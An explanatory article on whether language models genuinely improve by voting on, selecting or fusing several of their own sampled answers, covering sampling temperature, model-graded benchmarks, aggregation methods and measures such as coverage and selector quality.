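# Do Language Models Improve by Judging and Combining Their Own Answers, or Only Score Better?

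## Sampling, judging and scoring: the background

In June 2026 OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many language models through one interface, reported that fusing two runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 raised its score on a research benchmark from 58.8 to 65.5. In *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion*, Thomas attributed a meaningful part of the gain to the fusing step itself, since the same model produced both runs and fused them.

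A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Someone who asks it the same question twice will usually get two different answers, and results like OpenRouter's depend on this variation. Engineers collect several answers to one question, called candidates, and give them to a model, often the one that wrote them. A selector is a model that returns one candidate unchanged, while a fuser reads all the candidates and writes a new answer from them. Both are called aggregators. Benchmark scores often go up when an aggregator is added, but whether the answers are also better depends on why the candidates differ and what the score measures.

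### Why one model gives different answers

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial for non-specialists, describes how each token is produced. The model processes all the text so far and assigns a raw score to every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate routine, the decoder, then chooses the next token, which is added to the text, and the process repeats. The decoder can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding), or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, like rolling a loaded die. Deployed models draw at random by default, according to *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026).

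Temperature is the number that controls how loaded the die is. The decoder divides every raw score *z* by the temperature *T* before computing the probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a model is choosing among three tokens with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The top token's probability rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51% at 2. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) explains that at zero all the probability sits on the top-scoring token, which is greedy decoding again. The order of the tokens stays the same throughout, which is why *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026) says that temperature "does not change what the model knows". Two candidates from one model are two draws from the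 same distribution, so the first draw could have produced whatever the second one adds, leaving aside anything the model looks up along the way.

The draws can still differ widely. Hydari and Iqbal count roughly 10<sup>94</sup> possible twenty-token continuations for a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The differences are larger when the model works as an agent, which can search the web or run code as it goes. One different token early in the process may change a search query, which changes the pages the model reads, so two reports on the same question may rest on different sources.

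Sampling answers at random can make the average answer less accurate. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023), Chen, Aksitov and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo on grade-school maths problems. It got 73.4% of them right with greedy decoding, but 68.5% when they picked at random among answers sampled at a temperature of 1.0. People accept this loss because an aggregator needs varied answers to work with. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) treats temperature as this trade-off between reliability and diversity, and finds that mixing several temperatures usually adds only a little over one temperature tuned to the number of samples. Models differ in how high a temperature they tolerate. In the experiments of *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, some models kept their accuracy between 0.7 and 1.3, while the output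 of others collapsed.

Users can't always set the temperature. According to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), a request to Opus 4.8 that sets any non-default temperature returns an error. Even at a temperature of zero, the same prompt can get different answers, so a greedy baseline is somewhat noisy too. Computers round when they add, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits, and on servers that process requests in batches, that order varies with the batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, a difference in the last digits can change which one is picked.

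### What a benchmark score is

Answers to a checkable task can be marked without relying on opinion, such as a number or a program that passes or fails its tests. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) used multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter and marking is trivial. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly.

Nobody can mark a market analysis that way. *DRACO* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark in OpenRouter's test, points out that most real research requests call for open-ended work and human-like judgement. Human experts could mark such work, but slowly and at some expense, so benchmark builders mostly use another language model, the grader. The resulting percentages look like those from checkable tasks, and Chen and colleagues report both as accuracy. Their maths figure is the share of answers that matched the key,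 while their figure for TruthfulQA, a set of 817 open-ended questions designed to test truthfulness, is the share that a second model, tuned on human feedback, labelled truthful. That model agreed with human ratings about 90 to 95% of the time, and Chen and colleagues sensibly did not treat a difference of 0.1 points as meaningful.

One of the two main forms of model-graded score is the win rate. The grader compares two systems' answers to each question, and the score is the share of questions that one system wins, regardless of the margin. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that fuses the answers of three different models, and counted a win whenever the fused answer got the higher mark. The system beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 87 of 100 tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 86, but the average margins were 6.18 and 8.34 points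 respectively. When a grader sees both answers side by side, its verdict can also depend on which answer comes first. This is called position bias, and it is the best-known of the flaws listed in *Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025).

The other form is the rubric score. Each of the 100 tasks in *DRACO* has a list of about 39 criteria, which domain experts drew up with a model's help. Every criterion carries a weight. Errors carry negative weights, down to −500 for dangerous medical recommendations. The grader marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score for the task is

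$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of the weights of all criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive weights}}$$

with anything below zero counted as zero. Take an invented rubric with three desirable points worth 10, 6 and 4, and a penalty of −10 for a particular false claim. An answer that makes the first and third points scores 14/20, or 70%. If it also makes the false claim, it scores 4/20, or 20%. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

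Small changes to this scoring method can change the scores. *LifeSearch* (2026), a more recent benchmark, also uses pass-or-fail verdicts and weights. Wu and colleagues used *DRACO*'s rubrics but had their grader mark each criterion from 0 to 4 and allowed task scores below zero. A 70 from one of these set-ups isn't comparable with a 70 from another, even on the same tasks.

### The two jobs of a judging model

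The phrase "LLM-as-judge" covers any use of a language model to rate or compare answers, which includes two different jobs. A selector or fuser helps produce the answer, so it is part of the system under test. A grader measures the quality of the answer and should be separate from that system. Common usage blurs this distinction. Thomas, for example, uses "judge model" both for the model that works through the candidates and for the one that marks the finished answers. Wu and colleagues keep the jobs separate, using Grok 4.6 to fuse answers and DeepSeek Flash only to grade them.

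A made-up example shows how one model can end up both selecting and grading answers. Someone asks Model M whether a small bakery should replace its gas oven with an electric one, and M answers twice. Candidate A is four plain paragraphs with the correct running costs. Candidate B is longer, with headings and a neat cost table, but it uses half the true electricity price. As selector, M picks B. The people running the benchmark want a strong grader, and M is the strongest model they have, so they also have M mark both answers out of ten. An oven engineer then marks them independently.

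| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Average single run | With M as selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M's marks | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Engineer's marks | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

By M's marks, selection gained a point. By the engineer's, it lost two. The published result would be the gain.

M's marks could have been right, though. If the electricity price in B had been correct, the engineer might well have given 6 and 8 too, and every number in M's row would have been the same. We therefore can't tell from M's marks alone whether they are right. Using a different model as grader doesn't necessarily help if that model also over-rewards a neat table.

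### From a higher score to a better system

The usual argument is that the system scores higher with an aggregator than without one, so it is more capable. These two set-ups are the arms of the comparison. The argument needs five premises.

1. The two arms differ only in aggregation, or the comparison counts the extra cost.
2. The difference is larger than noise would produce.
3. The grader tracks quality equally well in both arms.
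4. The grader's errors are independent of the aggregator's preferences.
5. A higher score of this kind counts as capability.

Any one of these five can fail while the other four hold. On tasks with checkable answers, the third and fourth are almost guaranteed, because the marking doesn't depend on opinion. When a model grades the answers, researchers need to argue for all five.

Comparisons between systems most easily go wrong when the systems use different amounts of compute. Wu and colleagues' system makes five model calls for every answer, while each model they compare it with makes one. A single model given five times the compute might have improved as well. Thomas raises a similar possibility about Opus 4.8, which might have scored higher alone if it had been allowed more searches and other tool calls. In that case the improvement would be real, but it would be wrongly attributed to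 aggregation instead of the extra compute.

In Wu and colleagues' test, the fused answers scored on average 0.47 points higher than Claude Opus 5, the best of the three models whose answers were fused. The 95% interval ran from −0.69 to 1.61, so the data are compatible with no gain. Published error bars can also cover less than a reader would assume. *DRACO* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 59.8 ± 0.3, where the 0.3 is the spread over five gradings of the answers. That figure leaves out how much the score would vary with a different set of 100 tasks.

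Under the third premise, a grader can be generous or strict as long as it is even-handed. The appendix to *DRACO* has scores from three graders for the same systems, four of which are shown here.

| Grader | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini Deep Research | Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenAI Deep Research (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 59.8 | 59.0 | 46.7 | 52.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.7 | 37.8 | 31.9 | 31.7 |
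| Sonnet-4.5 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 58.7 | 49.4 |

GPT-5.2 is the harsher grader, and it is harsher on some systems than on others, so the gaps between systems also change. Opus 4.6 leads Gemini Deep Research by 0.8, 4.9 or 8.7 points, depending on the grader. *DRACO* describes the ranking as stable, which is true of the top four systems, but Opus 4.5 trails OpenAI's o3 system by 5.4 points under one grader and leads it by 9.3 under another. *Autorubric* (2026) similarly reports that on another benchmark, with 65 research questions, the gap between the top two systems was statistically significant with Sonnet-4.5 as grader (p = 0.003) but not with Gemini-3-Flash (p = 0.219).

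Uneven grading can distort an aggregation result. Suppose fused answers are longer, and the grader wrongly credits long answers with a tenth of the criteria they fail to meet. If the fused arm and the comparison arm both truly meet 60% of equally weighted criteria, the comparison arm would score 60 and the fused arm 64. Graders can be checked against human annotators. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) does this with 2,458 rubric verdicts. Good overall agreement would not show that the grader is equally accurate in each arm, which a fair comparison requires.

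The fourth premise can fail even then. Suppose the grader gets 10% of its verdicts wrong in both arms. In the single-run arm, half of those errors are too generous and half too harsh, so they cancel. In the other arm, a selector that shares the grader's biases favors candidates the grader scores too generously, and the split becomes eight to two. The score rises by six points with no change in quality, as in the bakery case but across a whole benchmark. This is harder to spot than a plainly inaccurate grader because the error rate is the same in both arms.

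Finally, even if the first four premises hold and the improvement of six or seven points is real, it is an improvement on one particular test. The tasks in *DRACO* are single, text-only requests in English, and Thomas notes that the benchmark contains no long-horizon tasks. The improvement also comes from arranging several calls to Opus 4.8, and the model itself has not changed. That distinction may not matter to a customer who reliably gets the better report, but it probably should matter to someone trying to work out what the model itself can do.

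## How a model picks from or combines its own answers

Every method of aggregating a model's answers starts with N candidate answers to the same question. The methods differ in how they use the candidates and in how many more model calls they need. Majority voting needs none, while repeated fusion can need more than a hundred.

An invented problem makes the differences easier to see. A school needs 50 pens. A shop sells them in packs of six at £4 a pack, and the school has a voucher for 10% off. How much does the school pay? Eight packs hold only 48 pens, so it has to buy nine. Nine packs cost £36, or £32.40 with the voucher. Suppose a model answers this question five times.

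| Candidate | Packs | Before the voucher | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | £32 | £28.80 |
| B | 8 | £32 | £28.80 |
| C | 8 | £32 | £28.80 |
| D | 9 | £36 | £36.00 |
| E | 8⅓ | £33.33 | £30.00 |

Answers A, B and C wrongly round the number of packs down. D has the right number of packs but leaves out the voucher. E applies the voucher but includes a third of a pack. All five final answers are wrong, although every step of the correct solution appears somewhere in the table.

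### Majority voting

Voting needs no judge, only a way to tell whether two answers are the same.

1. Ask the model the question N times at a temperature above zero, telling it to reason step by step.
2. Extract the final answer from each candidate with a short program, for instance one that looks for the number after the word "Answer".
3. Return the answer that occurs most often.

The method requires N calls to the model. Researchers call it self-consistency, after a 2022 paper by Xuezhi Wang and others. Chen and colleagues reason that a single line of reasoning can go wrong, but an answer is more likely to be right if several different lines arrive at it. The share of votes an answer receives also gives a rough measure of confidence.

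In the pen problem, £28.80 wins the vote with three of the five answers. Sampling more answers doesn't help when the model's most likely answer is wrong. If the model rounds down in 60% of its answers, £28.80 wins a majority 68% of the time with five answers and 85% of the time with 25.

Voting on programs takes an extra step, because two correct programs rarely match word for word. The usual solution is to discard the programs with syntax errors, run the rest on the same inputs, group those that produce the same outputs, and return one from the largest group. If the task's inputs don't distinguish the programs, someone has to generate more test cases. There is no equivalent method for a market analysis or a summary, so people turned to models to select the answer.

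### Selection by a model

Chen and colleagues designed universal self-consistency to extend voting to answers that a program can't count.

1. Sample the candidates, eight by default.
2. Put the question and all the candidates, numbered from 0, into one prompt.
3. Tell the same model to evaluate them, select the most consistent one "based on majority consensus", and begin its reply with that candidate's number.
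4. Return that candidate unchanged.

This takes N + 1 calls. The last call produces very little text, but the model has to read every candidate, so all N must fit in its context window (the most text it can take in at once).

Chen and colleagues prompt the model to judge agreement rather than quality because they expected agreement to be easier to judge. Their maths tests support this, since the model's choice matched the majority vote more often than the answers were correct. Many of the mismatches were ties, where the voting program takes the first of the leading candidates and the model may choose another because of how it is formatted. The model matched the vote less often with 16 candidates than with eight, perhaps because models count poorly over long prompts. The method also works when no two candidates agree exactly. On one question, every candidate gave a different list, and the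 model picked the one whose items appeared most often in the others.

If the model follows these instructions on the pen problem, it returns A, B or C and so reproduces the vote, including the shared error.

A small change to the prompt changes the criterion the model uses to select an answer. When Chen and colleagues asked for the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent one, the selected summaries overlapped more with human-written reference summaries. With that prompt, the model probably also favors longer answers, whether or not the extra length is useful.

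Other selectors try to find the best candidate directly. The version with the fewest calls again takes N + 1. Li, Feng and colleagues call it choose-from-N in *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025). For maths problems, they list the candidates in the prompt and tell the model to consider their consistency, choose a correct one, explain the choice, and end with the chosen candidate's number.

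Best-of-N usually means scoring each candidate separately. Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025), in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, write it as

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in Y} S(y, x)$$

where *x* is the question, *Y* the set of candidates and *S* a function that gives each candidate a score. *S* is often a reward model, which is a model trained to output a single number, typically from human preferences or from answers marked right or wrong. It can also be an ordinary language model with a scoring prompt. The one that Khairi and colleagues used shows the model the question and one candidate, tells it to act as a fair judge, and asks for a whole number from 1 to 5. A description goes with each number: a 1, for example, is for text that is unintelligible or seriously incorrect. With a language model as scorer, this costs 2N calls, N to write the candidates and N to score them. Candidates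 can easily tie on a five-point scale, so the system also needs a rule for ties.

Comparing candidates in pairs avoids having to define what a score of 3 or 4 means, but it takes many model calls. The selector is given the question and two candidates and picks the better one, and the program returns the candidate with the most wins. N candidates make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so five candidates make ten. Showing each pair in both orders to offset position bias doubles that to 20 calls, on top of the five that produced the candidates. A knockout tournament needs only four comparisons, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best candidate.

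Another method combines scores and votes. *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested a weighted vote, in which each candidate's vote counts in proportion to its score from a reward model.

A selector based on quality might well choose D in the pen problem, because D is the only candidate with enough pens. It would then return £36, which is still wrong. If E had been correct, this selector might have chosen it, whereas voting would still have returned £28.80. But a selector can only return one of its candidates, so its accuracy on a benchmark can't exceed coverage, the share of questions for which at least one of the N candidates is correct.

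### Fusion

The best-known fusion design, Mixture-of-Agents, arranges several different models in layers, with three layers by default (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*).

1. Six models answer the question independently.
2. Each of the six receives the question and all six answers, and writes a new answer.
3. A single model receives the question and the six new answers, and writes the final one.

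That makes 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 calls. In symbols, if $A_{i,j}$ is model *j* in layer *i* and $x_1$ is the original question, the input to the next layer is

$$x_{i+1} = \bigoplus_{j=1}^{n} [A_{i,j}(x_i)] + x_1$$

where ⊕ places the *n* answers inside a fixed prompt and + joins the question on. Wang and colleagues call this the aggregate-and-synthesize prompt. It tells the model that it has responses from various open-source models to the latest query and has to turn them into one high-quality response. It warns that some of the information may be biased or incorrect, and tells the model not simply to copy. The result should be refined, accurate, comprehensive and well structured. Some of these qualities concern the truth of the answer and others its presentation, and the prompt doesn't say which matter more.

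A fuser could follow this prompt by copying the candidate it judges best, which would make it a selector that uses more compute than it needs. To test this, Wang and colleagues had the same model choose one candidate instead of writing an answer, and fusion scored considerably higher. They also measured how much wording each fused answer shared with each candidate, and the overlap tended to be larger for candidates that the grader rated higher. Fusers therefore seem to draw more on the better candidates without just copying one of them, though both findings depend on a grader based on GPT-4. Writing good candidates and fusing them also appear to be separate skills, since WizardLM supplied the most useful candidates of the six models but was a mediocre fuser.

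Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, asked whether mixing different models was necessary. In their version, Self-MoA, one strong model writes all six candidates at a temperature of 0.7, and a fuser combines them in a seventh call with the same prompt as before. Candidates from one model differ less than candidates from six, but none comes from a weaker model. "Self" means that the candidates share one source, but the fuser can be a different model. In one of the main tests, WizardLM wrote the candidates and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat fused them.

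Self-MoA is also limited by the context window. Gemma 2 can take in 8,192 tokens, so Li and colleagues could fuse only four candidates at once with it. Their sequential version, Self-MoA-Seq, gets round this with a sliding window of six answers. Three are copies of the current fused answer, repeated deliberately to bias the fuser towards it, and three are new candidates. The fuser writes a new fused answer, which replaces the old one, and the window moves on to the next three candidates. If the first window holds six new candidates, working through 30 takes nine fusing calls, or 39 calls including those that generate the candidates. Fusing all 30 at once would take 31 calls in total.

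Li, Feng and colleagues' own method, Generative Self-Aggregation, is smaller. The same model writes three candidate answers and then fuses them in one call. For maths problems, the fusing prompt contains the candidates and instructions to consider their consistency and give a correct solution with clear reasoning and step-by-step calculations. For programming problems, the instructions are to review the candidates, write a function that solves the problem, and briefly explain it.

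The argument for fusing answers is that ordinary training gives models a lot of practice in writing and little in judging, so a model should do better when it writes an answer than when it has to name the best one. Li and colleagues could test this because their maths prompts for fusing and for choosing from N answers are almost the same up to the final instruction. Fusing did at least as well as choosing on every task in their main comparison. But the fusing prompt also has the model work through the problem again, while the choosing prompt only has it explain its choice, so the advantage may come from the additional attempt and not from avoiding a judgement. Fusing also requires some judgement, since the model must decide which of two conflicting steps to use.

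On hard science questions and short programming tasks, the advantage of fusing answers over choosing one with Llama 3 8B depended on how many of the three candidates were right. When all three were right, the model succeeded with either prompt. Fusion had a larger advantage when only one was right. When none was right, choosing failed by definition, but fusion still solved some of the problems. In one maths example, about wolves and cougars, two of the three candidates were wrong, but the fused answer was right and reached the result more directly than the correct candidate.

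In Fusion-of-N, Khairi and colleagues' alternative to best-of-N, the fuser must compare the candidate answers before it writes its own. The system shuffles and numbers five candidates, then puts them into a prompt with two instructions. The fuser first describes the candidates' strengths and weaknesses and how they differ in content, language quality and responsibility. It then writes a new answer that combines the strengths and avoids the weaknesses. It does both in a single reply, and the system keeps only the text inside double brackets. In early trials, Khairi and colleagues found it important to tell the fuser to drop the worst parts as well as use the best ones.

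| Method | Who writes the candidates | Who fuses them | Calls per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-Agents, three layers | Six different models, twice | One model | 13 |
| Mixture-of-Agents, two layers | Six different models | One model | 7 |
| Self-MoA | One model, six times | The same model or another | 7 |
| Generative Self-Aggregation | One model, three times | The same model | 4 |
| Fusion-of-N | One model, five times | The same model or a larger one | 6 |

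The last row includes tests where the model fused its own answers and tests where it fused another model's. The fuser in Khairi and colleagues' main tests was Command A, which has 111 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In some tests Command A had also written the candidates, so this was self-fusion. In others the candidates came from Aya Expanse, which has 8 billion parameters. A higher score in those tests could simply reflect the larger model's ability, so it is weak evidence that Aya Expanse can improve its own answers. Size does seem to matter for fusing. When Khairi and colleagues tried fusers of different sizes, the smallest did worse than the same model used as a scorer, and the largest did better.

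They also traced the wording of fused answers to its sources, this time with candidates from five different models. Most of the text matched passages in the candidates, and a small share was new.

Comparison and writing can also be two separate calls, for a total of N + 2. In the first, an analyst reads the candidates and lists where they agree, where they conflict and what only one of them mentions. In the second, a writer composes the answer from the question and this list, with or without the candidates themselves. In OpenRouter's system, the model that works through the candidates has the analyst's role. A person can read the list to see which conflicts the writer had to resolve. But an error that all the candidates share will appear on the list as a point of agreement, which may make the error look more reliable than it is.

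For the pen problem, the analyst's list would be short. Four of the five candidates apply the voucher. They disagree on whether the number of packs is 8, 8⅓ or 9. The writer can rule out 8 by multiplying, since eight packs hold 48 pens, which is too few, and can rule out 8⅓ because the shop doesn't sell thirds of a pack. That leaves nine packs, which come to £32.40 with the voucher.

A selector could not have returned £32.40, because the candidates' only answers are £28.80, £30 and £36. A fuser has the candidates in its prompt, but it can give an answer that none of them contains.

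This also means that a good result isn't guaranteed. The fuser may return £28.80, the answer that three candidates agree on. If E had been correct, the fuser could have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Even £32.40 wouldn't prove that the fuser had combined D's packs with the others' voucher, because every fusing call is also a new attempt at the question, and the fuser might have solved it afresh without using any of the five candidates.

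### Fusing in rounds

Mixture-of-Agents combines answers more than once. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) combine a single model's answers many times, borrowing the idea of a population from evolutionary algorithms.

1. Sample a population of N candidates, 16 by default.
2. Draw K of them at random, four by default, and have the model write an improved solution from the question and these four.
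3. Do this N times, with a new random draw each time, so that the 16 new solutions form the next population.
4. Repeat for T steps, ten by default, and return one solution at random from the final population.

Venkatraman and colleagues give the budget as N × T, or 160 calls. If the ten steps come after the initial sampling, as some of their descriptions suggest, the total is 176. The 16 calls within a step can run at the same time, but the steps must run one after another.

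Because each fusing call includes only four candidates, the prompt stays short however large the population is, and parts of the population can develop differently for a while. With K = 1, the method reduces to self-refinement, in which a model repeatedly revises a single answer. Going from one candidate to two gave the largest improvement. Increasing K further usually helped, with diminishing returns beyond three on most tasks.

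Ending with a random pick makes the test cleaner, since no selector or vote can contribute to the result. It works because the solutions become more alike with each step. Venkatraman and colleagues tracked the population's average accuracy and its coverage. Accuracy rose towards coverage, which stayed roughly level on maths and fell by 6 to 8% on a programming benchmark. If fusion often produced correct answers where no candidate had one, coverage should have risen. The repeated steps seem mostly to spread correct answers that some candidate already had, and occasionally to lose one. The averages could hide gains on some questions and losses on others, but this evidence suggests that fusion doesn't usually do what it did in the pen problem.

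A February 2026 version of the paper also applies the method to Gemini 3 Flash. Google doesn't reveal that model's full reasoning, so the fusing prompts contain summaries of it. The method needs candidates with some visible working, but they can be incomplete, since even an unfinished solution may contain a useful step.

### Training a model to aggregate

All the fusers described so far rely on a prompt alone. Researchers can also train a model to fuse answers, either by giving it fused answers to imitate or by rewarding it when its own are correct.

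In *From Drafts to Answers*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to combine answers by imitating examples, a method they call Aggregation Fine-Tuning. Each example has a question, several candidate answers and a target answer that combines them. The questions came from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 questions with answers from various models. In one version, those answers were the candidates. In the other, the model to be trained wrote ten candidates for each question and a reward model picked the best five. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, then wrote the target using the Mixture-of-Agents prompt. Training made the smaller model, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters, more likely to produce the target when given the question and the candidates.

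In use, the trained model writes five candidates, fuses them into five new ones, and fuses those into the final answer, which makes 11 calls. The number of calls understates the work, because a fuser has to read the candidates as well as write. Li and colleagues estimate the computation as

$$\hat{F} \approx L \cdot (2 \cdot N \cdot F) + F$$

where *F* is the cost of one ordinary answer, *N* the number of candidates and *L* the number of fusing layers. With five candidates and two layers, the total is 21 times the cost of a single answer.

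Because a larger model wrote the targets, the smaller one may have just learned to write like it, whether or not it saw the candidates. Li and colleagues checked this by training on the same targets without the candidates, and the resulting model scored lower. The candidates therefore contributed something, but the smaller model did not improve entirely by itself, since it had the larger model's help.

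Zhao and colleagues replaced imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Their fuser, AggLM, started as Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that reasons at length before it answers. They trained it on about 40,000 maths problems with known answers. For each problem, the original model wrote 128 solutions, which they divided into 16 sets of eight. The fuser read one set at a time and wrote its own solution. It received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the known answer and 0 if not.

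According to its prompt, any, all or none of the solutions may be correct, and the model should use them as starting points, correcting mistakes, filling gaps and combining useful ideas. The reward doesn't depend on how the model reaches its answer, so the model can learn to recognize a correct candidate or to construct a solution that none of them contains. In use, the method takes nine calls, eight to generate candidates and one to fuse them.

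The results depended heavily on the choice of training sets. Zhao and colleagues call a set easy if the majority answer is right and hard if it is wrong, as in the pen problem. A fuser can earn the reward on easy sets by copying the majority, but it succeeds so rarely on hard sets that it has little to learn from if trained on them alone. The researchers kept all the hard sets and added half as many easy ones. With no easy sets, or with all of them, the trained fuser was hardly better than the untrained model. With this mixture, its advantage over voting was largest where the candidates disagreed most.

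AggLM is trained against an answer key, so it gets no reward for matching a judge's preferences. Aggregation Fine-Tuning instead trains a model on another model's fused answers, which can teach it that model's stylistic preferences along with its corrections. However, answer keys exist only for tasks whose answers can be checked.

Reinforcement learning that doesn't include aggregation can worsen a model's results when it combines its own answers. Venkatraman and colleagues trained a small model in the usual way to solve problems directly, then ran their recursive method with it. It did worse than the untrained model in four of five tests. They also trained the model on a mix of ordinary problems and prompts that included four candidate solutions. This version clearly beat the untrained model in four of the five tests, including programming, although the training set contained no programming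 problems.

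## What counts as a capability gain

When a score rises after aggregation, people may call any of four things a gain in capability.

1. A single answer from the model is right more often than before.
2. The whole system is right more often, at a stated cost.
3. The system makes better use of ability the model already had, by returning right answers that the model was giving only some of the time.
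4. The system gets questions right when none of the candidates did.

A system can gain in one sense without gaining in the others. Majority voting may make a system more accurate without improving the model's single answers. A fuser that worked out the £32.40 in the pen problem would have gained in the fourth sense, but it might still lower accuracy across a benchmark.

The cost has to be stated because extra calls can increase accuracy. In *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026), an agent works on one physics olympiad problem by writing four solutions to each part, merging them in pairs, and merging the two results, which takes seven calls. According to the paper, a lighter version with two solutions and one merge should do somewhat worse at less than half the cost. Which version is better depends on how much a right answer is worth to the person paying.

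### The argument from unchanged weights

Aggregation doesn't change the model's weights. On one view, it therefore can't add a capability, because every candidate comes from a distribution the model already had, and the selector or fuser is the same model with a different prompt. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, take this argument seriously because it is supported by the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about whatever produced the data.

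The argument is sound about information, provided that the system looks nothing up and no other model takes part. But a model can contain an answer without being able to give it in one attempt. For comparison, the digits of a 300-digit number determine its prime factors, but finding those factors may take years of computing. Huang and colleagues accordingly describe self-improvement as using extra computation to extract "hidden knowledge".

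The argument would also wrongly rule out the gains a model makes by reasoning for longer. A reasoning model, which is trained to write out long working before it answers, has the same weights whether it writes ten words of working or ten thousand, but its benchmark score is the accuracy it reaches with ten thousand.

One practical reply is that users pay for the system's answers. Another is that developers can train the model, or a smaller one, on those answers, which does change some weights. The argument still rules out the claim that aggregation by itself improves the model's single answers.

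### Coverage and selector quality

How much a selector can gain depends on how often the candidates include a right answer. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of N independent candidates is right is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>N</sup>. The expected coverage is the average of this chance over all questions.

Selector quality measures how much of the available gain a selector captures. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, define it as

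$$s = \frac{Q - M}{O - M}$$

where *Q* is the mean quality of the selected answer, *M* that of an average candidate and *O* that of the best candidate. On a checkable task, *M* is simply the accuracy of one sample and *O* is coverage. Picking at random gives an *s* of 0, and always finding the best candidate gives 1. A selector that does worse than a random pick has a negative *s*.

A hypothetical benchmark has 100 questions. Each time the model answers a question, its probability of being correct is 0.9 for 40 of the questions, 0.6 for another 30 and 0.1 for the remaining 30. The model answers each question five times, and the system returns the majority answer. All the wrong answers to a question are the same, as when £28.80 appeared three times in the pen problem, so the right answer needs at least three of the five votes.

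| Questions | Chance that one answer is right | Score with one sample | Score with a majority of five | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.9 | 36.0 | 39.7 | 40.0 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 18.0 | 20.5 | 29.7 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 12.3 |
| All 100 | | 57.0 | 60.4 | 82.0 |

The selector quality of the vote is (60.4 − 57) / (82 − 57), or about 0.14, which means that voting achieves about a seventh of the gain a perfect selector would.

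On the hardest 30 questions, voting lowers the score from 3 to 0.3. The model has a one in ten chance of answering each of them correctly, so the chance of three or more correct answers in five attempts is under 1%. As in the pen problem, the vote selects a wrong answer because it is the model's most frequent one. Selector quality is about −0.3 on these questions, although it is positive overall. With unlimited samples, the vote would get the other 70 questions right and these 30 wrong, while coverage would approach 100.

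The assumption that wrong answers coincide matters a lot. If every wrong answer were different, two right answers would be enough to win the vote, and the score on the hardest 30 would rise from 3 to about 4.4 (with ties broken at random).

In the same figures, the remaining losses are, on average, 18 questions with no right candidate and about 22 with a right candidate that the vote fails to return. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) calls the first kind of failure coverage-bound and the second selection-bound. They need different remedies, because a better judge can help only when at least one candidate is right.

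High coverage can come from lucky guesses rather than hidden ability. A program that guesses at random on four-option questions has 76% coverage with five samples. For problems with open answers, where a lucky guess is unlikely, coverage is much better evidence that the model can sometimes solve them.

Maryanskyy and colleagues assume that a selector can gain almost nothing by choosing among samples from one model, meaning that *O* is close to *M*. This is untrue of small models on maths. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that with four solutions per problem from models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, coverage exceeded single-sample accuracy by 9 to 21 points on three benchmarks. The assumption is more reasonable for a strong model on an easy test. With larger models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, coverage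 was only 2.1 points above the majority vote.

### The generation-verification gap

A selector needs some way to tell right candidates from wrong ones. Researchers hope that checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with a sudoku, which may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the generation-verification gap, which is the average quality of a model's answers after filtering or reweighting them by the model's own scores, minus the average quality before.

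The arithmetic is simple when the model just accepts or rejects each answer. Suppose it answers correctly with probability *p*, accepts right answers at a rate *a* and accepts wrong ones at a rate *b*. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

Accuracy among the accepted answers is higher than the model's original accuracy, *p*, exactly when the model accepts a larger share of its right answers (*a*) than of its wrong ones (*b*). For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and accepts 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones has 75% accuracy among the accepted answers. If it accepts 80% of both, accuracy stays at 60%.

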